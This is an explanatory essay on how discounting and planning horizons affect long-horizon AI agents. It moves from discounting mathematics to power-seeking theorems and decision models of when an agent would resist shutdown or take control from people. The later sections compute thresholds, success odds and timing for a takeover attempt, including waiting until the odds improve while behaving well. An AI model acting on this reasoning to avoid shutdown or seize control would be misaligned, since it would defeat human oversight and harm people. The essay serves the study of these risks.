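# How discount rates and planning horizons shape the way long-horizon agents treat human welfare

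## What are a discount rate and a planning horizon, and how can human welfare matter to an agent?

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes, and the *discount rate* is how quickly that weight falls. Depending on the rate, a harm a century away can count for nearly as much as a harm tomorrow, or for practically nothing. Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years, and computer scientists build it into artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions by their expected consequences. An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it considers those consequences. The main concern here is very capable agents, up to a superintelligence, which is an agent far more capable than any person or institution. *Human welfare* means how well people's lives go, now and in the future.

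### The discounted sum

The standard model goes back to a five-page article by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. The agent divides the future into steps, scores each step by how good it is, multiplies each score by a weight that shrinks with delay, and adds up the results:

V = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is the value the agent gets in the present step, u₁ the value in the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an outcome one step away counts for 90% of its value and an outcome ten steps away for 35%. With γ = 0, the agent is *myopic* and gives no weight to anything beyond the current step. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it is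 simple and looks like the one for compound interest.

For long spans, it is easier to use a yearly *discount rate* ρ, roughly the percentage by which the weight of later outcomes falls each year. When one step is one year, γ = 1/(1+ρ). An agent with a low rate is patient. The weights below are calculated from this formula.

| Delay | 3% a year | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
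| 100 years | 0.052 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00000000000015 | 0.000048 | 0.37 |

The three agents would agree about most things over ten years, but their valuations differ enormously over a thousand. The 3% agent gives an outcome a thousand years away about one seven-trillionth of its face value, while the 0.1% agent gives it more than a third.

Suppose an agent values human welfare and discounts it at 1% a year. The welfare of someone living 1,500 years from now then has a weight of 1/1.01¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00000033, so the welfare of a million such people counts for about a third as much as that of one person today. At 0.1% a year, it counts for as much as the welfare of roughly 223,000 people today.

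The shrinking weights have a finite total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), and the first n steps hold a share 1 − γⁿ of it. The *effective horizon*, about 1/(1−γ) steps or 1/ρ years, holds roughly 63% of the total. It is about 33 years at a rate of 3%, 100 years at 1% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the log ε / log γ steps needed to include all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. To capture 99%, the three agents need about 156, 463 and 4,600 years. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same definition to extend its results to any time-consistent weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence, because the effective horizon then has an upper limit at every age of the agent.

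An agent can still act on outcomes beyond its effective horizon if the stakes are large enough. The 1% agent, for example, will act on an outcome 1,500 years away if the stakes are about three million times larger than those of the present alternative.

### Cut-off dates, exponential curves and hyperbolic curves

A planning horizon can be a hard cut-off. An agent with a cut-off at 50 years gives full weight to everything before that date and none to anything after it. It would have no objection to a plan that delays a disaster from year 49 to year 51, because it ignores the disaster once it falls past the cut-off. An agent that discounts at 2% a year would give the two dates almost the same weight, 0.38 for year 49 and 0.36 for year 51.

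The sum with constant γ uses *exponential* discounting (called geometric when time comes in steps). Each further year of delay reduces the remaining weight by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, the weight after a delay t is 1/(1+kt), where k sets the steepness. This weight drops fast at first and then flattens.

Human choices look more like the flattening curve. In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money in a month, a year or ten years would be worth as much to them as $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which Frederick and colleagues convert into yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. But when Frederick and colleagues compared average rates across many studies and left out those with horizons of a year or less, the decline disappeared, so it may be mostly limited to short delays.

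The shape of the discount curve matters because a hyperbolic agent can change its mind with no new information. With k = 0.2 per day, an agent choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values the $110 at 110/1.2, or about $92, so it takes the $100. If both payments are moved 30 days later, it values the $100 at 100/7, or $14.29, and the $110 at 110/7.2, or $15.28, so it prefers to wait for the $110. But if it keeps the same curve and measures delay afresh each day, then 30 days later it will face the first choice again and take the $100. An exponential agent compares 100 with 110γ in both cases, so it makes the same choice each time.

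*Time consistency* means that a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay from the present, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) restates this result as the condition for trade-offs between two future dates to stay fixed as time passes. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the weights also depend on the agent's age and proved more generally that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights at any later time are its original weights multiplied by a constant.

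A planning horizon with a fixed end date satisfies that rule. An agent that cares about everything up to 2100 and nothing afterwards, for example, will apply the same relative weights in 2030 and in 2090. A rolling horizon, such as "the next ten years", violates the rule because the years it covers change as time passes.

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward once, whenever it chooses. The reward starts at 1/2 and grows with each step the agent waits, to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. At every step the agent sees that the next reward is larger and plans to collect it, then makes the same plan again when the next step comes, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would collect the reward at 3/4, because further growth would no longer make up for the delay.

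In simulations for *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), exponential agents never acted inconsistently, and hyperbolic agents did so at only one of the tested values of k. At that value, the agent planned at every step to take the small immediate reward once more and then leave for the larger delayed one, but it never left. Lattimore and Hutter also remark that game-playing programs with a rolling search window seldom have serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless waiting.

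Time inconsistency affects how far people can rely on an agent's plans. An agent may sincerely plan to compensate them in 30 years and reverse the plan in year 29. Some agents could foresee such a reversal. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent that knows its discount weights will shift still has a rational policy, and that it may gain by giving something up now to bind its later self.

### Why an agent might discount

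Two agents can have identical weights for different reasons, and those reasons determine what happens when circumstances change. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and reserve "time preference" for a preference for immediate over delayed utility as such. *Pure time preference*, in that narrow sense, means giving later welfare less weight only because it is later, not because it is uncertain or because future people will be richer.

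Returns on investment give an agent a reason to discount future money even if it has no pure time preference. If a fund reliably earns 5% a year, about $7,600 today grows to $1 million in a century. An agent that will owe $1 million in damages in 100 years therefore needs to set aside only about $7,600 now, even if it cares about the victims exactly as much as about people alive today. This reasoning applies only to harms that money can repair. Years of life can't be invested to produce more years later, so a rate of return alone doesn't determine how much weight to give future welfare.

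Uncertainty also lowers the expected value of later outcomes. A gift with a 60% chance of reaching its recipient is worth 60% as much as one that is sure to arrive, whatever the date. Forecasts usually get worse further into the future, so this often looks like discounting by time. But if a distant event is easy to predict, uncertainty barely lowers its value, while discounting by time still does.

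The risk that an agent's stream of value will end affects its choices in the same way as a higher discount rate. Let the *hazard rate* h be the chance per year that the stream ends, for example because people shut the agent down. The chance that the stream survives t years is (1−h)ᵗ, so an outcome in year t has an expected weight of γᵗ(1−h)ᵗ = [γ(1−h)]ᵗ. The agent should therefore choose exactly as it would with no such risk and the lower discount factor γ(1−h). In continuous time, the weights e^(−ρt) and e^(−ht) multiply to give e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. An agent with ρ = 1% and a 2% yearly chance of shutdown plans as if ρ were 3% and there were no shutdown risk, and its effective horizon drops from 100 years to 33.

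This idea predates the algebra used to express it. In 1834 the economist John Rae noticed that people in dangerous places and trades save little, and wrote that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals".

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a result by the biologist Peter Sozou about how an agent's discounting depends on what it knows about the hazard rate. A known, constant hazard gives exponential discounting, while uncertainty about the hazard gives other curves. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which is one natural choice, the curve is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1+kt). The paper illustrates this with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million. If the stranger instead offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million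 in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate can greatly increase the weight an agent gives to the far future. Suppose an agent thinks its yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. If it knew the hazard was 1.55%, the average of the two, the weight after 1,000 years would be about 0.0000002. Under the actual uncertainty the weight is about 0.18, roughly a million times more, because there is a 50% chance that the hazard is 0.1%, which would give the agent about a 37% chance of surviving that long.

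Such an agent will keep to its plans, unlike the hyperbolic agent with the $100, if it learns from its own survival. After 30 safe days it has reason to think the hazard is lower than it feared. Once it updates, day 30 and day 31 have the same relative weights as they did at the start, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Its preferences reverse only if it keeps applying the same steep discount curve from the present, however long it has survived. Experiments do not quite settle which kind of agent people are. In the studies of reversals that Frederick and colleagues review, subjects made the near and the distant choice at the same time, and researchers did not bring them back a month later to see whether they switched.

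A hazard is equivalent to a discount rate only if the agent cannot influence it. An agent that can lower its chance of shutdown may act to do so, whereas it cannot change a fixed preference for the present. The relevant hazard also depends on the agent's goal. An agent that values only its own future rewards loses everything when it ends, but one that values people's welfare loses much less, because their lives go on without it. For the second agent, the relevant hazard is closer to the chance that humanity ends.

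### Is discounting part of the goal, or a symptom of limits?

People who think about machine minds have disagreed over how much a very capable agent would discount the future. On one view, nearly all discounting is a heuristic. A weak chess program looks only a few moves ahead, so it grabs pawns and falls for sacrifices, and it seems to value short-term gain over the result of the game. On a faster computer, the same program becomes more far-sighted. By the same reasoning, an agent that does not age, rarely faces danger and predicts well has few reasons to discount. On this view, a designer should leave discounting out of the agent's goal and let it work out any remaining reasons to discount as circumstances change.

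The opposing view is that the chess program's limited foresight is different from not caring about the future. The program's goal is to win, and a win in fifty moves is as good as a win in five, even though the program misjudges positions that far ahead. On this view, how much an agent cares about the future is a prior question to how it calculates, and an agent may simply have a goal that gives less weight to later value. There is also a practical reason for such a goal. Without discounting, an agent that expects to play go forever, and can always improve a little by taking another week of lessons, might keep studying and never play. (A later section discusses agents that do not discount at all.)

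The second view seems right about the concept of rationality, which doesn't rule out a goal that includes pure time preference. But the first view usefully predicts that discounting caused by an agent's limits should shrink as those limits do. In principle, one could distinguish the two sources of discounting by making an agent's situation safer and more predictable and checking whether its discount rate falls. Any discounting that risk and ignorance don't explain would come from the agent's goal or from a mistake. So a weak system's impatience is poor evidence of how impatient a stronger one would be, unless one knows what causes it.

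### Whose years?

The effect of a yearly discount rate depends on which clock measures the years, a question that hardly comes up for humans. Suppose a machine thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, so that one calendar year contains 1,000 *subjective* years of its thought. If it discounts at 3% per subjective year, 99% of its weight falls within 156 subjective years, as calculated above, or about eight calendar weeks. An outcome one calendar day away loses nearly 8% of its weight, and an outcome one calendar year away keeps only about one part in seven trillion. Almost nothing that people do at their own pace after those eight weeks could matter to such an agent.

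The objection is that the discount rate should not be tied to thinking speed. It would more naturally depend on how long the agent expects to keep receiving value and how far ahead it can predict better than chance. An agent with a 1% chance of shutdown per calendar year and no other reason to discount has an effective horizon of 100 calendar years, however fast it thinks. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, that is 100,000 years of its own time, which makes it extremely patient. Returns on investment also support tying the rate to calendar time, because a forest or a factory does not grow faster when its owner thinks faster.

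The objection is convincing for discounting that comes from risk, prediction or returns, because these depend on calendar time. A machine that wears out after a certain amount of computation is a partial exception. The objection cannot rule out a goal with pure time preference per subjective year, and it is hard to show that every agent's discount rate must follow its expected lifetime. Speed alone therefore does not make an agent short-sighted, unless someone builds that link into its goal or training produces it by accident.

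### Three ways welfare can matter

Whether people appear in the discounted sum depends on what the agent scores. An agent can want something for its own sake (*final value*) or only as a means to something else (*instrumental value*), and this distinction gives three cases.

An agent's goal may not include human welfare at all. If an agent wants only to compute digits of π, each u in the sum is a count of digits, and nobody's happiness or suffering changes the total. The discount rate still affects people, but only through the projects it makes worthwhile. A patient agent may find it worth spending decades on new power stations and computers, and people may live on the land it would use or be able to switch it off.

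Human welfare may matter to an agent as a means to its other goals. Suppose the same agent relies on human technicians, and a health programme for them uses 10 units of value now and yields 1 extra unit every year from next year on. At a discount rate of ρ, that yield is worth 1/ρ today. This is about 33 units at 3%, so the agent runs the programme, but only 5 units at 20%, so it does not. A lower discount rate therefore helps the technicians, as long as the agent needs them and they work better when healthy.

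Welfare may also be part of the goal itself, so that each u includes how well people's lives go in that year. An agent can value welfare both as part of its goal and instrumentally, as a government does when it cares about its citizens' welfare and also needs their taxes. When welfare is part of the goal, the discount rate directly sets how much weight the agent gives to people's welfare at each date. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, a year of good life 70 years from now counts for about half as much as one today.

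## Does patience give an agent more reason to take control away from people?

The agent whose only goal is to compute digits of π has nothing against people, but they can switch it off, and they use resources it could use to compute more digits. If it could permanently take control away from people, nobody could switch it off or refuse it anything again. The further ahead it plans, the more digits this control would protect.

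Patience usually strengthens an agent's reason to take control away from people, but only by increasing the weight the agent gives to a lasting gain that control would bring anyway, such as the removal of a threat. An agent that nobody threatens and that already has everything it can use gains nothing from control at any discount rate. A patient agent also has more to lose if an attempt fails.

### Why patient agents tend to keep their options open

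In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, an idea researchers now call *instrumental convergence*. For example, an agent has to be running to compute digits or make paperclips, and spare resources help with almost any project. On this view, most goals give an agent some reason for *power-seeking*, or acting to gain or keep control over resources and future options.

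Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into theorems. They use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, and its action there determines the probability of each next state. Each state has a reward, and the agent acts to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. Turner and colleagues assign these rewards at random, rather than assuming a particular goal, and work out which actions are optimal for most of the assignments.

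*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an explainer that accompanies the paper, gives a small example. An agent can take candy now or wait. If it takes candy, it stays in the candy state forever. If it waits, it spends one step in a waiting state and then chooses between chocolate and a hug, either of which also lasts forever. Let c and w be the rewards for candy and waiting, and let m be the larger of the rewards for chocolate and a hug. The discounted average reward per step is c for candy and (1−γ)w + γm for waiting, where γ is the discount factor.

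Suppose candy gives a reward of 0.6, waiting 0.2, chocolate 0.9 and a hug 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.2 + 0.7γ, so the agent takes the candy if γ is below about 0.57 and waits if γ is higher. Patience can also lead the agent to take the candy instead of waiting. If candy gives 0.5, the waiting state gives 0.9 and nothing reachable from it gives more than 0.3, an impatient agent waits and a patient one (γ above 0.67) takes the candy.

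Across all reward assignments, these shifts favor waiting on balance. When each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, waiting is optimal with probability (3+γ)/6. This is 50% for a myopic agent, 65% at γ = 0.9 and 67% as γ approaches 1. The probability approaches two-thirds because a very patient agent's choice depends only on which permanent state is best, and two of the three permanent states are reached through the waiting state.

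The effect grows with the number of options. If shutdown replaces candy and the waiting state leads to 99 permanent states instead of two, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.5 − 0.49γ that shutdown is optimal. That is 50% for a myopic agent (γ = 0), about 6% at γ = 0.9 and 1% as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over all the reward assignments and excluding the reward of the state itself. Power also depends on γ. In one of their examples, one state gives immediate access to two permanent states, and another gives access to three after a delay of one step. The second state has more power only if γ is above 2/3. So a patient agent and an impatient one can seek power through different actions.

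One of the theorems holds for every discount factor. If one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers, step for step, then entering the larger branch tends to be optimal. Here "tends" means that if the rewards in any assignment are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. The requirement that one branch contain a copy of the other is hard to satisfy. Even the candy example fails it, because nothing in the candy branch corresponds to the step spent waiting.

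At γ = 1 a much looser condition is enough. The agent then cares only about its long-run average reward, which depends on the loop of states it settles into and not on the rewards it collects before that. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to settle in the larger set of loops. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other loops within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they look nothing like the game's real score.

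How close to perfectly patient an agent must be for this to apply depends on the environment, and there is no general figure. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. An early version of the paper, which assumed independent rewards for each state, also proved that such actions are more often optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The later version drops the independence assumption and leaves this second result to future work.

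Gaining power is not always optimal, even for patient agents. In another of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with three permanent options, but two of those options are also available by the other route. Two thirds of the reward functions favour the other route, because for them the more powerful state is a detour. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they have no theorem about when an agent's search for power leaves others with less.

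### Thorstad's objections, and some replies

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems are far from showing that agents would disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that would find power useful will not necessarily pursue it at the expense of everything else it values, much less pursue total and permanent control.

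The π agent has none of these scruples, by assumption, so the bank example does not apply to it, but another part of the objection does. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as taking over. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent can be without anyone else losing control. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that instrumental convergence supports fears of a catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions.

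This seems right. The best reply is to state the missing assumptions for a particular situation: how likely people are to shut the agent down, what the agent would lose by taking control, and whether a milder alternative exists. The argument then becomes a calculation, which may or may not favor taking control.

Thorstad next objects to the method of counting options, using an example that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike, then the number of states never mattered, and counting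 them shows little about shutdown either.

This is a strong objection to counting states, but another argument reaches the same conclusion. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares the sets of results an agent could bring about, where a result is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If an agent that stays on could produce the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, then staying on offers everything that shutdown offers, and usually more. Dreamland makes no difference if the agent cares about the world outside, because an agent that stays out of Dreamland can also leave the world alone. An agent that cares only about its own internal states might well go in. But the argument leaves out the costs of staying on, and Tarsney accepts that one real option rarely offers everything another does.

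Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its rewards. He imagines an agent that prefers shutdown to everything else. Most ways of swapping its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. Thorstad himself would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a version of him that prefers to rob her, and adding more possible crimes to the list would produce many more such versions, but none of this makes him likely to have turned out that way. If training gives an agent reasonable values, it doesn't matter how many bad values it could have had.

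Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offer a partial reply in their 2023 study of the goals that agents learn. Several goals can fit an agent's training equally well and still differ in new situations. An agent that learns one of these goals "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation", as quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026). This limits the shuffling to goals that training has not ruled out. The argument still depends on which of those goals training tends to produce, and Thorstad argues that the harmful ones may be rare for systems with a good grasp of morality and instructions. *The Veto Variable* also urges caution about applying results for optimal agents to trained ones.

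Turner has since become more critical than Thorstad in one respect. In a 2023 note on his explainer, he wrote that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", the work of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The theorems are therefore best read as results about agents that maximise a discounted sum, and they do not show that training will produce such agents.

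For agents of that kind, Tarsney finds a real but limited tendency to seek power. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes worthless wants a better chance at the few good ones, and these aims can call for quite different kinds of power. Power-seeking is easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach, because that serves either agent. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. His framework has no discount factor, so it does not show how patience would affect that choice.

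### Putting a price on control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a simple model that includes the discount factor. The agent earns a reward r for each step it runs. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p per step, after which it earns nothing. At any step, the agent can take control at a one-time cost C. The attempt always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can shut the agent down.

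If the agent never takes control, the chance of shutdown acts like any other hazard and lowers its discount factor from γ to γ(1−p):

V(stay) = r + γ(1−p)r + γ²(1−p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1−p))

If it takes control at once, it pays C, earns nothing in that first step and then earns r in every later step:

V(take) = −C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr/(1−γ)

Taking control pays if the second value is larger, which means that C must be below a threshold C*:

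C* = r × [γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))]

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, secure control is worth 99 steps of reward, before subtracting what the agent gives up to gain it, and staying under people's control is worth 50.25. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 48.75 steps of reward to remove a 1% chance of shutdown per step. The table gives this threshold for other values, calculated from the formula, in steps of reward.

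| Chance of shutdown per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1% | −0.9 | 8.0 | 499 |
| 1% | −0.2 | 48.75 | 908 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 89.8 | 989 |

A negative number means that the agent would not take control even if it lost no reward by doing so. In every row except the first, the threshold rises steeply with patience. At a 0.1% chance of shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.9 has no reason to take control, while one with γ = 0.999 would give up almost 500 steps of reward to do so.

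When nobody ever shuts the agent down, staying is worth r/(1−γ) and taking control is worth γr/(1−γ) − C. Taking control is therefore worse by r + C, however patient the agent is, because the agent loses one step of reward and C in the attempt and gains nothing.

The model also has a patience threshold. If control is free (C = 0), the two values are equal when (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is γ = (1−√p)/(1−p), which simplifies to 1/(1+√p). At p = 0.01 this is about 0.91, an effective horizon of only 11 steps, although the agent could expect to run for about 100 steps before a shutdown. So an agent in this model doesn't need extreme patience to find free control attractive.

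That number is somewhat suspect because it comes entirely from the step of reward that the agent loses during the attempt. If an agent could make the attempt instantly and without losing any reward, it would gain from removing a threat however impatient it was, as long as it gave some weight to the future. The threshold also depends on how long a step is. The model's steps have no defined length, so eleven steps could be 11 days or 11 years.

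Saklakov also claims, citing Turner and colleagues, that a misaligned agent will sooner or later take control for almost all reward functions. Their theorems support a weaker claim about what is optimal for most shuffled rewards, and in the candy example a third of the reward functions favour the closed branch even at γ = 1. Saklakov's own formulas are more informative than his general claim, because they show that agents equally indifferent to people may or may not take control, depending on p, γ and C.

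The result also depends on the assumption that the agent earns r per step both before and after taking control, which makes security the only benefit of control. Suppose control also brought extra land and computers that raised the reward by 10%. Then even with no risk of shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.99 would gain 8.9 steps of reward from control before counting the cost, while one with γ = 0.9 would lose 0.1 steps. Patience would then strengthen the reason to take control even though people posed no threat.

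Control might instead lower the reward, because the agent loses people's help. If it halved the reward and the chance of shutdown were 1%, an agent with γ = 0.99 would do slightly better by leaving people in control, but one with γ = 0.999 would still gain about 400 steps of reward. (A later section looks at repeated cooperation, which can make people's help worth much more.)

The model also treats shutdown as a total loss, which doesn't fit every goal. If the π agent cares about digits no matter what computes them, and people would replace it with another machine that computes them equally well, it loses little by being switched off.

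### If the attempt can fail

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. In the extension below, which is not in his paper, an attempt succeeds with probability q and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Tarsney left this case open. The extension also uses continuous time, so the agent no longer loses a step of reward by trying.

Let the agent earn r per year, discount at ρ and face a hazard rate h for as long as people can shut it down. Staying under their control is worth r/(ρ+h), and secure control is worth r/ρ. With C = 0, an attempt pays if

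q × r/ρ > r/(ρ+h), that is, if q > ρ/(ρ+h)

Suppose an agent under people's control has a 1% chance each year of losing all future reward, and secure control would remove that risk. If the agent discounts at 10% a year, it needs a 91% chance of success to justify trying to take control. At 1% it needs 50%, and at 0.1% only 9%. At the 0.1% rate, it values staying under people's control at 91 years of reward and secure control at 1,000, so it would accept a gamble that fails ten times out of eleven. It would accept even worse odds if failure left it with some reward.

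If taking control means giving up an amount of reward C, the required chance rises by ρC/r. When C is 20 years of reward, the agent with a 0.1% discount rate needs an 11% chance instead of 9%, and the agent with a 1% rate needs 70% instead of 50%. No chance is high enough for the agent with a 10% rate, because everything it could gain is worth only 10 years of reward.

People can change these numbers through h as well as through C and q. If they could credibly lower the yearly chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1%, the agent with a 1% discount rate would need a 91% chance of success instead of 50%. But they would give up most of their use of the off switch, which they may need if an agent behaves badly.

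The 9% figure holds only if control makes the agent safe forever. Suppose the agent also faces a hazard b that control cannot remove, such as hardware failure, a natural disaster or a rival agent. This hazard applies both before and after the attempt, so it works like a higher discount rate, and the required chance becomes (ρ+b)/(ρ+b+h). The last column of the table uses b = 1% a year.

| Discount rate | Value under people's control | Value of secure control | Chance needed | Chance needed if a 1% hazard remains |
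|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years of reward | 10 years | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 50 years | 100 years | 50% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 91 years | 1,000 years | 9% | 52% |

The remaining hazard hardly affects the impatient agent, but the most patient one now needs better than even odds. As ρ falls towards zero, the chance of success needed falls only to b/(b+h), or 50% here. So a very low discount rate makes an agent willing to act on a small chance of success only if control would remove nearly everything that threatens it. That seems unlikely in a world with many powerful actors. Tarsney reaches a similar view with a different argument, that we can infer relatively little from instrumental convergence about agents in a world where nobody can hope for near-absolute power.

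### Now or later?

In Saklakov's model, the agent takes control immediately or never, because waiting adds risk and can't make taking control worthwhile if it isn't already. But Saklakov notes that this result depends on a fixed cost and guaranteed success, and that the analysis would be more complex if the agent could become more capable over time.

The extended model can deal with one such case. Suppose the chance of success is q and rises by q′ per year. An agent that waits a little longer earns its ordinary reward in the meantime and will have better odds, but it risks being shut down first and receives the benefits of control later. Setting these against each other, the agent should wait as long as

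q′ > hq − ρ(1−q)

For a very patient agent the last term is almost zero, so the agent should wait as long as its chance of success is growing at a faster percentage rate than the hazard rate. Consider an agent with a 0.1% discount rate, a 1% hazard rate and a 50% chance of success. It would gain a great deal from an attempt today, since it needs only a 9% chance to break even. But it should still wait if its chance is rising by more than about 0.45 percentage points a year. If the chance is rising by 2 points a year, an attempt now is worth 500 years of reward and an attempt next year is worth about 515.

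If that improvement continued until the chance reached 95%, the agent would do best to wait more than 22 years. This plan would be worth about 760 years of reward, even though people would shut the agent down before the wait ended roughly one time in five.

A higher discount rate makes the right-hand side of the rule smaller, so an impatient agent has more reason to put off an attempt to take control. It cares more about the reward it is sure to get this year and less about what control would secure later. Patience alone therefore doesn't make an agent wait, but it does give the agent a strong reason to make the attempt at the best moment and little reason to object to a long delay if the odds improve. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence about a patient agent if its position has been getting stronger all along.

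The risk of being replaced can give an agent reason to act sooner. If people keep developing new systems, an agent may expect to be replaced by one with different goals, and this risk adds to h. Suppose it raises the yearly hazard from 1% to 20%. The chance of success the agent needs to justify an attempt then falls from 91% to 33% at a discount rate of 10%, from 50% to about 5% at 1%, and from 9% to 0.5% at 0.1%. Now suppose the agent with the 0.1% discount rate has a 50% chance of success, rising by 2 points a year. An attempt now is still worth 500 years of reward, but an attempt next year is worth only about 426, so the agent should act now.

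The same thing happens if the agent's chances are getting worse, for example because people's safeguards are improving faster than its own abilities. Unlike a constant risk, a known replacement date creates pressure to act only as the date approaches. An agent that is sure nothing will happen to it for five years loses nothing by waiting, and it collects its ordinary reward in the meantime. An agent that cares about its goal and not about itself has little reason to hurry if its successor would pursue the same goal.

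### If people can act first

So far the chance of shutdown has been fixed, but people choose whether to shut an agent down, and they may do so because they expect it to turn against them. Saklakov models this as a game in which each side makes one choice. Each cell of the table lists people's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | high, high | very low, value of taking control |
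| People act first | moderate, zero | low, low |

Let Δ be the value of taking control minus the value of staying under people's control. Saklakov claims that if Δ is zero or more, there is no peaceful equilibrium, meaning no peaceful pair of choices from which neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. People expect that the agent would fight if trusted, so they act first, and the agent expects this and fights. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Patience raises Δ whenever people might shut the agent down, so the claim implies that a sufficiently patient agent with no concern for people cannot live in peace with them.

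The central step holds when Δ is positive, because an agent that people trust then does better by fighting, so trust and cooperation are not an equilibrium of this game. When Δ is exactly zero, the claim is wrong under the usual definition of equilibrium, because the agent gains nothing by switching to a fight.

It is less clear that conflict must follow. Saklakov calls acting first people's dominant strategy when Δ is zero or more, meaning it is best whatever the agent does. In his table, though, people do better by trusting an agent that cooperates. The outcome then depends on the agent's payoff when both sides attack, which he does not give. If that payoff is above zero, the agent does better by fighting back than by being shut down, and mutual attack is an equilibrium. If it is below zero, an agent that expects an attack would cooperate and accept shutdown. People who expect it to cooperate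 would trust it, but a trusted agent would fight, which would give people a reason to attack first. In that case the only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random, so they sometimes end up at peace.

A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace either. Saklakov holds Δ fixed, but remarks that an agent that expects an attack in effect faces a higher p. By the earlier formula, an agent with γ = 0.99 that would have to give up 20 steps of reward to take control leaves people alone if the chance of shutdown is 0.1% per step, because its threshold is 8. If people become nervous and raise that chance to 1%, the threshold rises to 48.75 and taking control becomes worthwhile. People's distrust can therefore make an otherwise safe agent dangerous, which then justifies the distrust.

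The claim also assumes that people and the agent both know Δ, and that each knows the other knows it. Yet Saklakov argues elsewhere in the paper that checking whether Δ is negative may be computationally infeasible for an advanced system. People would then have to act on an estimate, and they might strike first at an agent that had no reason to fight. The game also allows each side only one move, which rules out partial trust and promises that either side could test over time. These may matter most when both sides expect to deal with each other for decades.

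## Does a very long horizon make human welfare negligible?

A very patient agent might treat people badly even if they pose no threat to it. The future could last for millions or billions of years, so whatever happens to people over the next century is a tiny share of all the value the agent expects, and seems small enough to ignore.

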